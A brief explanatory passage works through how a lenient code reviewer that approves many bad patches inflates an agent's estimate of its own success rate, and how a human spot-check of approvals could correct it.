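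Wrong feedback can leave an agent overconfident even when it has a track record. Suppose a reviewer approves every good patch but also approves 40% of the bad ones. An agent with three good patches in ten would get about 5.8 approvals on average, and its forecast of its success rate would fall from 75% to 63%, whereas accurate feedback would lower it to 43%. With more feedback from the same reviewer, the forecast would eventually settle at 58%, still almost twice the true success rate of 30%. If the engineer checked a sample of the approved patches herself, she could estimate the reviewer's error rate and correct the record.
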